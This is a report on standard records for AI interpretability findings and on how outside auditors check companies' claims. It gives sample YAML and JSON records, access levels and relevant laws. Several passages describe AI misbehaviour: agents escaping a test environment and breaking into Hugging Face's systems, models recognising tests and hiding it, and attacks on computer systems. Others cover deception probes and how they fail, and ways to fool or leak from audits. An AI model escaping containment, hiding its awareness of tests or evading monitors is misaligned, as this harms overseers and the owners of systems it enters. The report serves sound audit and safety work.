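Biologists faced a similar problem with microarray measurements of gene activity. The results depend on the sample, the array and how researchers process the raw measurements. In 2001, Brazma and colleagues published MIAME, short for Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment. It listed six kinds of information to report: the design of the experiment, the design of the array, the samples, the laboratory procedure, the measurements, and the controls used to make arrays comparable. Leading journals soon began to require it.

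The same community developed the MAGE-ML format to go with the rules. Spellman and colleagues described it in 2002. It used XML, a text format that labels data with nested tags, and could represent an experiment in great detail. Software could process it reliably, but it was too complicated to write by hand. In 2006, Rayner, Rocca-Serra and colleagues judged it impractical for laboratories without dedicated computing support.

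MAGE-TAB uses tables that researchers can edit in an ordinary spreadsheet program. One file describes the investigation, another describes the array, and a third links each sample, step by step, to the data file that came from it. MAGE-TAB could still meet MIAME's requirements, so laboratories could switch to the simpler format without reporting less information.

The rules and formats did not guarantee that anyone could repeat an analysis. *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues, 2009) covered 18 articles from *Nature Genetics*, published in 2005 and 2006. Two teams of analysts independently tried to reproduce one table or figure from each article.

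| Outcome | Articles |
|---|---|
| Reproduced in principle | 2 |
| Reproduced partly or with some discrepancies | 6 |
| Not reproduced | 10 |

Attempts failed mainly because the data were unavailable. Most of the discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of the data or of how the authors had processed them. MIAME was meant to provide both the data and these details, and Ioannidis and colleagues called for stricter enforcement. The study did not test whether the original conclusions were wrong, and its sample of 18 articles from one journal was small.

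Interpretability has an advantage here because a journal or repository could run a validator and rerun a small part of an experiment before accepting the result. The history of MAGE-ML also suggests that the part people fill in should be short. Software can record checksums, versions and settings while the experiment runs, so the researcher only has to write the claim, the reasons for the controls and what failed.

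### A complete record

The record below describes an imaginary experiment on the "Texas" step, and only the model's name is real. It extends the idea behind the Gene Ontology's evidence codes by including the details of each test. It would also provide a place for test results, which Neuronpedia's graph schema has no field for.

```yaml
id: texas-step-001
claim:
  observation: "Removing two features weakens the correct answer"
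  interpretation: "The model identifies Texas before its capital"
  scope: "12 English prompts about cities in Texas"
  unexplained: "How the features affect later layers"
model:
  name: google/gemma-2-2b
  weights_checksum: "9f2c..."
  dictionary_checksum: "41ab..."
  hook_point: "MLP output, layer 18"
  features: [1204, 7731]
method:
  test: ablation
  changed: "the two features, at every token position"
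  replacement: "average over 500 reference prompts"
  metric: "score for Austin minus score for Sacramento"
  averaging: "mean of the 12 differences"
settings:
  planned_before_test: true
  prompt_tokens_checksum: "c730..."
  reference_tokens_checksum: "88d1..."
  precision: bfloat16
  code_version: "a61e..."
result:
  before: 3.2
  after: 0.9
  range_of_falls: [0.0, 4.1]
controls:
  - test: "Remove two random features, 100 times"
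    average_after: 3.1
    lowest_after: 2.6
  - test: "Replace the features with zero instead"
    after: 0.4
  - test: "Remove them on prompts about French cities"
    metric: "score for Paris minus score for Rome"
    before: 2.9
    after: 2.9
negative_results:
  - "No effect on 3 of the 12 prompts"
  - "Features inactive on the phrase 'Lone Star State'"
replication:
  - by: "Another laboratory, using its own code"
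    prompts: "40 new ones"
    before: 3.0
    after: 1.2
status:
  observation: replicated
  interpretation: provisional
  depends_on: ["label-1204", "label-7731"]
  competing_claims: []
  updated: 2026-11-20
```

The observation and the interpretation have separate statuses because the second laboratory repeated only the ablation. Its result supports the claim that these features affect the answer. It gives less support to the claim that the model identifies Texas first, because that claim also depends on the features' labels. If someone revised a label, software could find this record through `depends_on` and flag the interpretation for review.

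The random features are a control to show that removing just any two features would not have the same effect. The zero replacement shows whether the result depends on how the features are ablated, and the French prompts show whether the features matter for capitals in general. The negative results also limit the claim, because a model that answered correctly on three prompts without these features must have another way of reaching the answer, at least on those prompts.

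### Errors the record would and would not catch

A program could catch some errors without understanding the experiment. It could reject a record that lacks a control or a checksum, or that doesn't state the ablation used. It could warn a user who compares scores based on different metrics. It could also rerun the code and find that a team had scored only some of its examples.

A reader would have to catch other errors, but the record would make them easier to spot. If the status were "supported" but the circuit had retained −4.2% of the performance, the reader could see the contradiction. A reader could also see that a control was too easy, for example if it compared two random features that are almost never active with two that are active on every prompt.

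The record could not prevent selective reporting. A team might run 20 tests, publish the best one and leave `negative_results` empty. `planned_before_test` would help only if the team had deposited the plan somewhere that reliably recorded the date. Two laboratories using the same faulty software could also replicate each other's mistake.

The hardest problem is that several circuits can explain a behaviour equally well. Lan and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who argue that this may be a basic limit of the field's methods. For example, a model might have two heads that both carry "Texas", either of which is enough to produce "Austin". A circuit with only one of these heads scores 100%, whichever head it includes. Removing either head from the full model has no effect, so someone who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither matters.

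In this case, removing both heads would reveal the backup, and the two circuits could become one claim that either head is enough. The group-operation networks were harder because both teams had examined the same kind of neurons and disagreed about what they computed. The `competing_claims` field could have linked the two explanations and recorded that the existing tests did not distinguish them, but someone would still have had to discover the five vectors.

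## Exchange between companies and outside auditors

A detailed record shows what a team did, but if the team studied a closed model, readers have to trust the reported numbers. An outside auditor can check more if the company also provides stored activations, remote access for querying the model's internals, or the weights. Most auditors currently get none of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside evaluations as typically relying on black-box access, in which evaluators send inputs to a model and see only its outputs.

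### One claim at four levels of access

In a hypothetical example, a company claims that a probe detects deception in its chatbot. According to the company's record, its team tested the probe on 500 lies and 500 honest replies. The probe had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that it scored a random lie above a random honest reply 99% of the time. At the company's chosen threshold, the probe flagged 95% of the lies and 1% of the honest replies.

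An auditor who has only the record can check whether the conclusion follows from these numbers. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie in everyday use, a million replies would contain 1,000 lies, and the probe would flag 950 of them. It would also flag 9,990 honest replies, so fewer than 9% of its alarms would be correct. The auditor can also look for controls, such as the test with scrambled labels that Lan and colleagues recommend, but can't tell whether the company miscalculated the 0.99.

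With stored activations, the auditor can recalculate the score. The company would provide the labels, the probe's weights $w$ and bias $b$, and the average activation $x$ for each reply. The probe's score for a reply is then

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

For activations with 4,096 entries at 16 bits each, the file for all 1,000 replies would be only about 8 MB. The auditor could also run the scrambled-label test by training new probes on the same activations. However, the company chose the replies, and the auditor can't be sure that the activations came from those replies.

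Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested a similar kind of cheating on small classifiers. A dishonest developer answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to make the swap hard to detect. Simulated auditors who saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, however many queries they made. When they could also see the raw score and all the hidden layers, their average AUROC rose to about 0.69. Detection was still far from certain, and the result may not carry over to large language models.

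Remote queries let the auditor choose new test cases, which matters a great deal when testing for deception. Goyal and colleagues also trained probes on four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies in the training data came from models instructed to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. With the most data and full access, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on new lies of this kind, but only 0.67 on other kinds. In one of these other kinds, the model answered differently under pressure than in neutral conditions. The Llama and Mistral probes scored 0.49 and 0.47 on it, no better than guessing. A company could truthfully report only the 0.99 and still mislead readers about how well its probe works.

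The auditor may not need to see every layer. On the original kind of lie, adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes trained on one hidden layer from 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers (0.90). Some probes did well using only the text of the reply, with scores from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. A record should include a text-only score, because a probe that uses activations may score little better than one that uses only the text.

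If the remote service allows interventions, the auditor can remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model stops lying. Lan and colleagues recommend a causal test like this because a probe can pick up something that merely accompanies deception. A probe that fails the test could still be a useful detector, but the company could not claim to have found what causes the lies.

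With the weights, the auditor can repeat everything without relying on the company's server, and can train the model further to see whether it learns to lie without setting off the probe. The auditor still needs to know what the company counts as a lie. Goyal and colleagues counted a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise got right. A company with a different definition could get a different score from the same model.

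### What system cards disclose

Developers publish some findings about internals in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an investigation into whether the model recognises when researchers are testing it. The team compared the model at different stages of training and found that features related to fake or suspicious content had become more active on tests for misbehaviour. Suppressing representations of this kind made the model misbehave more in some tests.

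The card presents these results as text and charts. Outsiders cannot recompute them because Anthropic has not released the weights, the feature dictionary or the activations. Outsiders can analyse the saved links in Anthropic's attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they cannot recalculate the weights of those links. They can fully check findings about Google's Gemma 3 because the model and its Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries are public.

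### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks from 1 January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three laws appears to require evidence about a model's internals or set a format for it. If a company's framework relies on a deception probe, an Illinois auditor may have to decide what evidence to ask for, and two auditors could ask for different things.

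Incident reports may not give outside auditors the information they lack. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues report that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting because SB 53 defines critical incidents narrowly. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

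The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to covering internals because it deals with evaluators' access. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. It accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which they match to three levels:

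| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

On this reading, a company could meet the "best practice" standard without showing evaluators anything inside the model.

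The names of the access levels are also ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for access that can include activations, and "white-box" for access that adds gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for access to server logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not the model's internals. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could read, change and save. It should also state how long the auditor had. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

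### Sharing results without sharing the weights

Remote execution already works for open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, runs large models on its own hardware. A researcher writes an NNsight program, NDIF runs it inside the model, and the researcher gets back only the values the program saves. If a company ran a similar service for its own model, an auditor could test a probe with a few lines like these:

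```python
with model.trace(reply, remote=True):
    x = model.model.layers[20].output
    score = (x @ w + b).mean().save()
```

The auditor would receive one number instead of thousands for each token. But because the auditor chooses $w$, they could set one entry to 1 and the rest to zero, with no bias, and get the corresponding entry of the average activation. Repeating this for all 4,096 entries on the same reply would give them the full average activation. To prevent this, the company would need to limit the number of queries or approve the probe in advance.

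A company can also commit to a result before it releases a model. It combines the record $r$ with a long random string $q$, and publishes a checksum of the two:

$$c = H(r \,\Vert\, q)$$

A company can disclose a checksum calculated from a record and a random string, then later give both to an auditor, who recalculates the checksum. If the company has changed the record, the checksums won't match. The random string keeps the result secret in the meantime. Without it, someone who knew everything in the record except a two-decimal score between 0 and 1 could try all 101 possible scores to find the one that matches the checksum.

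A commitment shows that the result has not changed, but not that it was correct. To rule out selective reporting, the company could first publish a numbered list of planned tests, then a commitment for each result.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to prove which model and audit code produced a result. The company and the auditor load the model and the test into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can certify which code it ran. The environment runs the test and publishes the results with checksums of the weights and the audit code. The company keeps its weights private, and the auditor can keep the test questions private so the company cannot prepare for them. Users can later check that their replies come from the audited model, which an auditor with a copy of the weights could not establish.

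The proposal concerns benchmarks, but the audit code could in principle include a probe. Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy tools must become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale.

### Working inside the company

Auditors can also work at the developer's offices. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access employees have. The pilot OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants.

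Goodfire's assessment is the most relevant to internal evidence because its researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026) comments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

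Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

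A standard record could mark each missing value as "withheld", "not tested" or "not applicable". Otherwise, readers could mistake a control experiment that the company removed from the record for one that nobody ran. Users of the Gene Ontology made a similar mistake when they took a missing annotation to mean that a gene lacked the function.

Records would also need to state the model's stage of training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A checksum of the weights for each version an auditor examines would show whether a finding applies to the released model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, so one audit could cover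 many versions.

### Why companies withhold internal evidence

The main commercial concern is trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that evaluators could take information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, despite publicly supporting editorial independence. Proposals include having employees watch evaluators as they work and barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

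The concern has some basis. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that outsiders can infer details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. A list of hook points would directly reveal the number of layers. A company could give auditors the full list and use arbitrary codes in the public version. However, codes would not resolve a conflict that a person who has dealt with the laboratories described to Reuters: information companies consider secret can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

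The passages that activate a feature most strongly could come from private conversations, so sharing them could violate users' privacy. A company could instead find new examples in public text, and let auditors examine the originals in a clean room, an isolated environment that information cannot easily leave. But public text might lack examples for some features, particularly those that respond to unusual uses of the model.

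Internal findings could also help people remove a model's safeguards, for example by identifying the direction involved in refusing requests. Ordinary users of a closed model can't use that direction because they can't change the model's activations. Someone who had stolen the weights could use it, but they could probably find it themselves with published methods. A list of prompts that get past a deception probe would be more dangerous, because anyone could try them. The company could publish the probe's failure rate and show the prompts only to auditors.

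Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, on-site reading rooms and logs of what evaluators open. Other industries already use such measures. But setting them up takes staff time, and some AI companies may not have anyone with the right experience.

### Controlled access to human brain data

Neuroscientists have long had to share sensitive data. Iyer, Maxson Jones and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem*, compared seven US archives and interviewed 34 people, including scientists, archive staff, ethicists and patient advocates. The archives control access in different ways:

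- DANDI makes data fully public or keeps it under a temporary embargo.
- DABI, which holds recordings from electrodes inside people's brains, also has private datasets. Researchers must apply to the owner, and some datasets require a data use agreement.
- NeMO, an archive for genetic data, can restrict human data to approved users.
- OpenNeuro requires researchers to remove facial features from brain scans before they upload them.

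Interviewees complained that every archive has its own procedures. Researchers may also have to submit the same data to a BRAIN Initiative archive and to one run by the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), and some interviewees worried that this duplication would introduce errors. The BRAIN Initiative's sharing policy doesn't specify a penalty for researchers who ignore it. Archive staff also worried about long-term funding.

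Consent was the hardest problem. A participant may agree to limited sharing through one archive, but another may be unable to enforce the same limits. Better standards can also increase the risk to privacy. One ethics scholar said that easily combined data is also "a prime target for misuse", for example by someone trying to identify participants.

If several of an AI company's public feature records contained example texts from one conversation under a shared identifier, a reader could piece them together and perhaps work out who wrote them. The company might therefore use different identifiers in the public records and let only auditors see which texts belong together. A user's permission to use a conversation for one purpose, such as training, would not necessarily cover sharing it with an auditor.

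The archives also had some success getting researchers to follow standards by refusing data that did not meet them. In October 2023, NIMH graded 157 data-sharing plans for research on people, and 36% needed revising or redoing. Plans for other research did worse. NIMH staff attributed the difference to established archives, whose clear rules made the plans easier to write. An AI regulator or audit organisation could similarly refuse a report until it contained the required fields.

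### Evaluation logs

Companies and auditors can already exchange results from ordinary tests of a model's answers fairly easily. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, saves each test as a log file containing the task, the model and its settings, and the input, conversation, answer and score for each question. Apollo Research and METR have adopted Inspect. An auditor and a company that both use it can open each other's logs in the same viewer without converting them.

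Such a format is easier to agree on because nearly all chat models take text and produce text. Developers of a log format don't have to decide what a feature is or how to number a model's layers. The logs can still be useful for internal evidence, because they identify the exact conversation that a measurement came from. A record of one probe score could refer to a log like this, with invented field names and values:

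```json
{
  "evaluation_log_checksum": "77c1...",
  "sample_id": "lie-0412",
  "epoch": 2,
  "tokens_used": "reply only",
  "activations_file": "layer_20.zarr",
  "row": 412,
  "probe_score": 2.31,
  "withheld": ["system prompt"]
}
```

An auditor could use the sample's identifier to read the conversation, check whether the reply was a lie, and find the reply's activation in row 412. The `epoch` field is necessary because Inspect can run the same question several times, and a model may lie on only some attempts.

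## When to fix a standard, and who maintains it

People who develop evaluation logs can rely on chat models taking in and producing text, but findings about model internals have no equally stable basis. Since 2023, interpretability researchers have changed the unit they prefer to study four times, and two of the largest teams have changed what they want to use the findings for. Anyone who fixes a format now has to guess which of these changes will last.

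### From neurons to features and partly back

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues wrote that the neuron turns out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". When they rated the neurons of a small model for interpretability, the median score was 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project from the same year found that, even by its most generous measure, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

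Researchers therefore turned to SAE features, and in 2025 many moved on to transcoders to trace links between features. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* introduced text descriptions of activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues had already used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

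Researchers then returned to neurons. Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, estimated in October 2026 that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. In November, Tigges and colleagues reported that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Later that month, Shone and Dunlap found that steering a model with neurons works about as well as steering it with directions from trained methods.

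The return to neurons is already disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Whether large models look simpler therefore depends on whether one measures the share of neurons or the number.

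The older units are also still in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 introduced a new kind of SAE that averages over a whole turn of conversation. Neuronpedia published a model for text descriptions and updated a set of SAEs on Hugging Face within about a week of each other. A format would have to support several units at once, regardless of which is most popular.

### What the large teams want now

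Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work on problems that bear directly on safety. They held up Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests as an example to follow. When researchers subtracted one direction linked to this recognition, the model's misbehaviour rate rose from 0% to about 8%. They did not need a catalogue of the model's features to do this. In a companion post, the team argued that near-complete understanding is unnecessary for a significant impact.

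Anthropic followed a year later, shifting from trying to fully explain networks to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including attacks on real computer systems. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text already underlie monitors Anthropic runs in production.

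### The case for waiting

A standard agreed in mid-2024 would probably have required every finding to name a dictionary, a layer and a feature number. Within a year, that rule would have fit cross-layer transcoders poorly, because one of their features can write to many layers. It also wouldn't have suited text descriptions, which have no feature number, or neurons, which have no dictionary. Each time, the maintainers would have had to rewrite the standard, or researchers would have ignored it.

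In 2024, teams judged an SAE by how closely it reconstructed activations and how few features it used, so a standard fixed then would almost certainly have required both scores. Nanda and colleagues now think they would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on concrete tasks. For instance, they had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this mostly turned out to be false. Requiring teams to report reconstruction error would have given them all a reason to keep improving a score of doubtful value.

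The word "circuit" has no settled definition. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that theories of how circuits develop give very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit, and that the field needs a clearer ontology of computation before it can settle the question. The best unit may also differ between parts of a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to represent extra features in superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If so, researchers would need learned features for the residual stream but could use raw neurons for the MLP layers.

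The field is also small. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on this kind of interpretability, so a committee of ten people each giving one day a week would take 1–2% of that effort. A premature standard could also put people off altogether, as MAGE-ML did in genomics because it was too complicated for laboratories without computing support.

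### The case for acting now

Lan and colleagues accept most of this. They think it was good for interpretability to start free-form, and that nobody yet knows exactly what good practice is. But they argue that after years of results, the field has enough experience to begin setting minimum requirements, and that without them it risks filling up with studies of uncertain quality. Failed replications and partial results also get lost, so other people repeat the work.

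The volume of findings makes a shared standard more urgent. In Neuronpedia's first year, its users wrote more than 10,000 explanations of neurons by hand. By March 2025, the site had over 50 million explanations, and software must have written nearly all of them. Reading them at five seconds each would take one person about 35 years of full-time work. Agents now run experiments as well as write labels, as in the work by Tigges and colleagues. Only other software can keep up with this output, and it needs the model, the test and the result to be in known fields.

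If researchers wait to set a standard, the formats of the most popular tools become the standard by default, with all their gaps. For example, Neuronpedia's graph schema became the usual way to exchange attribution graphs, even though a valid file can omit the feature dictionary.

The shift towards practical work strengthens the case for some parts of a standard and weakens it for others. A team that investigates why a model attacked a computer system has to show which version of the model it examined, on which tokens and with which software, but it may never need a format for circuits.

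### Which parts survived the shifts

A fair test for each part of a standard is whether a record from 2023 would still make sense in December 2026.

| Part | What changed between 2023 and 2026 | Sensible treatment now |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums, token IDs, precision, software version | Nothing important | Fix it |
| What a test changed, measured and compared | Little, because researchers can ablate neurons and features alike | Fix a short list of fields |
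| Hook points | Tools renamed them, and new architectures added more | Fix it, with version numbers |
| Arrays of activations | The length and meaning of one axis | Fix the layout and let the record describe the axis |
| Kind of unit | Nearly every shift added one | Keep an open list |
| Graphs | New types of node, then triples for attention | Leave to extensions |
| Descriptions | Labels grew into paragraphs, and researchers began to describe outputs too | Free text with a few typed fields |
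| Vocabulary of functions, matches between models | Researchers never agreed on either | Wait |

Neuronpedia's history fits this pattern. Lin created it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. It later covered SAE features, attribution graphs and text descriptions, then added a large new collection of neurons in November 2026. A 2023 record of "neuron 300 in layer 10" would be useful again today if it identified the exact weights. The score attached to its label would be much less useful, because the tests have changed.

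The identifiers and provenance fields are also cheap to record automatically, but a researcher may be unable to reconstruct them a year later.

### How to keep a standard changeable

The usual solution is a small core that everyone supports, plus extensions that only some people need. NWB already works this way. For interpretability, the core could consist of the parts marked "fix" in the table, and each new unit would start as an extension. The top of a record might then look like this, with invented names:

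```yaml
core: "1.2"
extensions:
  - name: signed-neurons
    version: "0.3"
    needed_to_interpret: true
  - name: display-groups
    version: "1.0"
    needed_to_interpret: false
```

The last field in each entry specifies how an older program should handle an extension it doesn't support. The program can safely ignore `display-groups`, which only affects how a graph looks. It should not interpret a record that needs `signed-neurons`, because a neuron such as the one that adds "John" has the opposite effect when its activation changes sign. A field like this would have helped when Neuronpedia added attention data to its graphs.

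Version numbers need a rule that people follow. Under the common convention, a change from 1.2 to 1.3 adds something optional, and a change to 2.0 means older programs could misread the file. Every record should state the version it follows, and maintainers should keep old versions available.

Sometimes the contents change while the format stays the same. Anthropic's J-lens reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which they calculate quite differently. It still consists of one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens without changes to the software that uses it. A core that stored a matrix, a layer and a checksum would have worked for both.

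Names eventually go out of use too. Deleting them would make old records unreadable, so a standard should keep each retired term and point to its replacement. TransformerLens's `hook_resid_pre` is a real name that could have an entry like this invented one:

```yaml
term: hook_resid_pre
status: retired
retired_in: "2.0"
replaced_by: hook_in
exact_for: "models with one residual stream"
```

The final line matters because the two names refer to different activations in models with several parallel streams. Software could update most records automatically and leave the records for those models to a person.

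Maintainers also need a rule for moving an extension into the core. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many internet protocols, requires at least two independent implementations that work together before a specification becomes a full standard. A similar rule here would keep out any unit that only its inventors use.

### Whether AI can do the converting instead

Converting directly between $n$ formats takes $n(n-1)$ one-way converters, while converting through a common format takes $2n$. For eight formats, that is 56 converters compared with 16. This was a strong argument for a common format when a programmer had to write each converter.

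AI coding agents have considerably weakened the case for standardizing file layouts. As early as March 2025, Lin used a single prompt to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a working new app from Neuronpedia's components. An agent that can read two libraries' source code can probably also write a converter between their files, and rewrite it when either library changes. If incompatible layouts were the only problem, there would be little reason left to agree on a standard.

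But no converter can restore what nobody recorded, such as the pruned links of a graph, the control experiments or the tests that failed. An agent can recover some missing settings by trial and error. Suppose a file contains a few feature values but doesn't say whether the team used a start-of-text marker, scaled the activations or subtracted the decoder bias. An agent with the model and the dictionary could try all eight combinations and keep the one that reproduces the values. It could not do this for a closed model, or for an open one if the file had no values to check against.

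A language model might also fill a blank field with a plausible guess, which is worse than leaving it blank, so converted records should mark every inferred value. Having the agent write a conversion program is also safer than having it rewrite each record. At 99.9% accuracy, converting Neuronpedia's 8.6 million neurons record by record would leave about 8,600 scattered errors. A faulty program tends to make the same mistake every time, which makes the mistake easier to catch.

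AI conversion works well with a shared schema, because an agent can run a validator on its output and fix what fails. With AI conversion, researchers have less need to agree on file layouts, but they still need to agree on what they must record.

### Neuronpedia as the centre

Decode Research, the small organisation behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, is the closest thing to a maintainer of a common format today. It depends on grants and donations. In *Neuronpedia*, an early request on the funding site Manifund, Lin asked for introductions to possible supporters. In his 2025 announcement, he thanks the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which all fund AI safety projects. Decode also takes public donations through Ashgro, which hosts the project.

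Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects* shows how thin the staffing has been. A donor who funded the full request praised Lin's engineering but regretted that the team's main member with a research background had decided to leave. The grant was meant to bring in another researcher.

Maintainers' limited time directly affects the schema. Lin wrote in 2025 that adding new kinds of data through collaborations did not scale well, because the team had too little engineering time and had to check each implementation with the researchers. The team also paused most major changes for two months to prepare the code for public release.

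The code and data in that release have an open licence, so others could keep a copy of the site running if Decode closed. They would find it harder to agree on who decides what goes into the next version of the schema. If three laboratories each ran their own copy and added their own fields, their formats would be incompatible again.

### Who else could maintain it

A company could pay the engineers, but its interests and ownership can change. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. Competitors might hesitate to depend on a format that OpenAI controlled. A company can instead hand over a tool. Anthropic, for example, has announced the donation of one of its open-source alignment tools.

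A consortium of the people who build the tools would probably make the best decisions, since they would have to implement them. The Gene Ontology began in much this way, although it needs paid curators as well as meetings. Interpretability researchers are used to working across organisations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, Decode Research and several universities. However, agreeing on which data fields to make compulsory is much harder than agreeing on a list of open problems.

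Formal standards bodies are neutral and follow a clear procedure, and regulators can cite what they publish. They are a poor fit for anything that changes every few months, but they might suit checksums and provenance, because those have hardly changed.

Government institutes can maintain this kind of software, as the UK AI Security Institute does with Inspect, but public funding can end. NWB lost its main grant in February 2026, and The Transmitter reported that the fruit fly database had secured funding for only one more year.

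For now, the most realistic arrangement is probably for a small group of tool developers to control the core of the standard, with Neuronpedia as one of several platforms that use it. Funders could pay for its upkeep directly. Setting aside 5% of ten $500,000 interpretability grants for shared infrastructure would raise $250,000.

### What laboratories have done together

The best evidence of what laboratories will do voluntarily is a joint project on circuits from August 2025 involving Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports that four teams divided up the development, training and comparison of eleven types of transcoder, partly to avoid duplicating work. They released trained transcoders for two open models, a training library and a new version of circuit-tracer.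 Anthropic had also spent a lot of time helping the others implement its method properly.

Lin was an enthusiastic participant, so his view that a single team would have been slower is not neutral. Still, competing companies did share code and trained models without a formal agreement on formats. They converged because they all wanted to use the same new tool and someone was willing to teach them.

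The circumstances were favourable because all five organisations were interested in the same method at the same time and none had to abandon an established format. That common interest didn't last long. Google DeepMind's team was already changing direction that year, and by December 2026 Goodfire was promoting neurons and Anthropic had moved its main effort elsewhere. Laboratories seem willing to build something together while they need it, but maintaining it afterwards is less interesting, and someone will have to be paid to do it.

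### Why a researcher would comply

Most researchers will adopt a format if it saves them time the same day. Someone who puts a new dictionary into Neuronpedia's format gets searchable pages for its features, tools for steering the model and an API without building any of them, and the data ends up in a shared format as a side effect. Saving time is also why SAELens spread, and why brain-scan researchers accepted the file-naming rules of BIDS. A provenance record could offer a similar benefit if a single command could use it to rerun an experiment on a new model.

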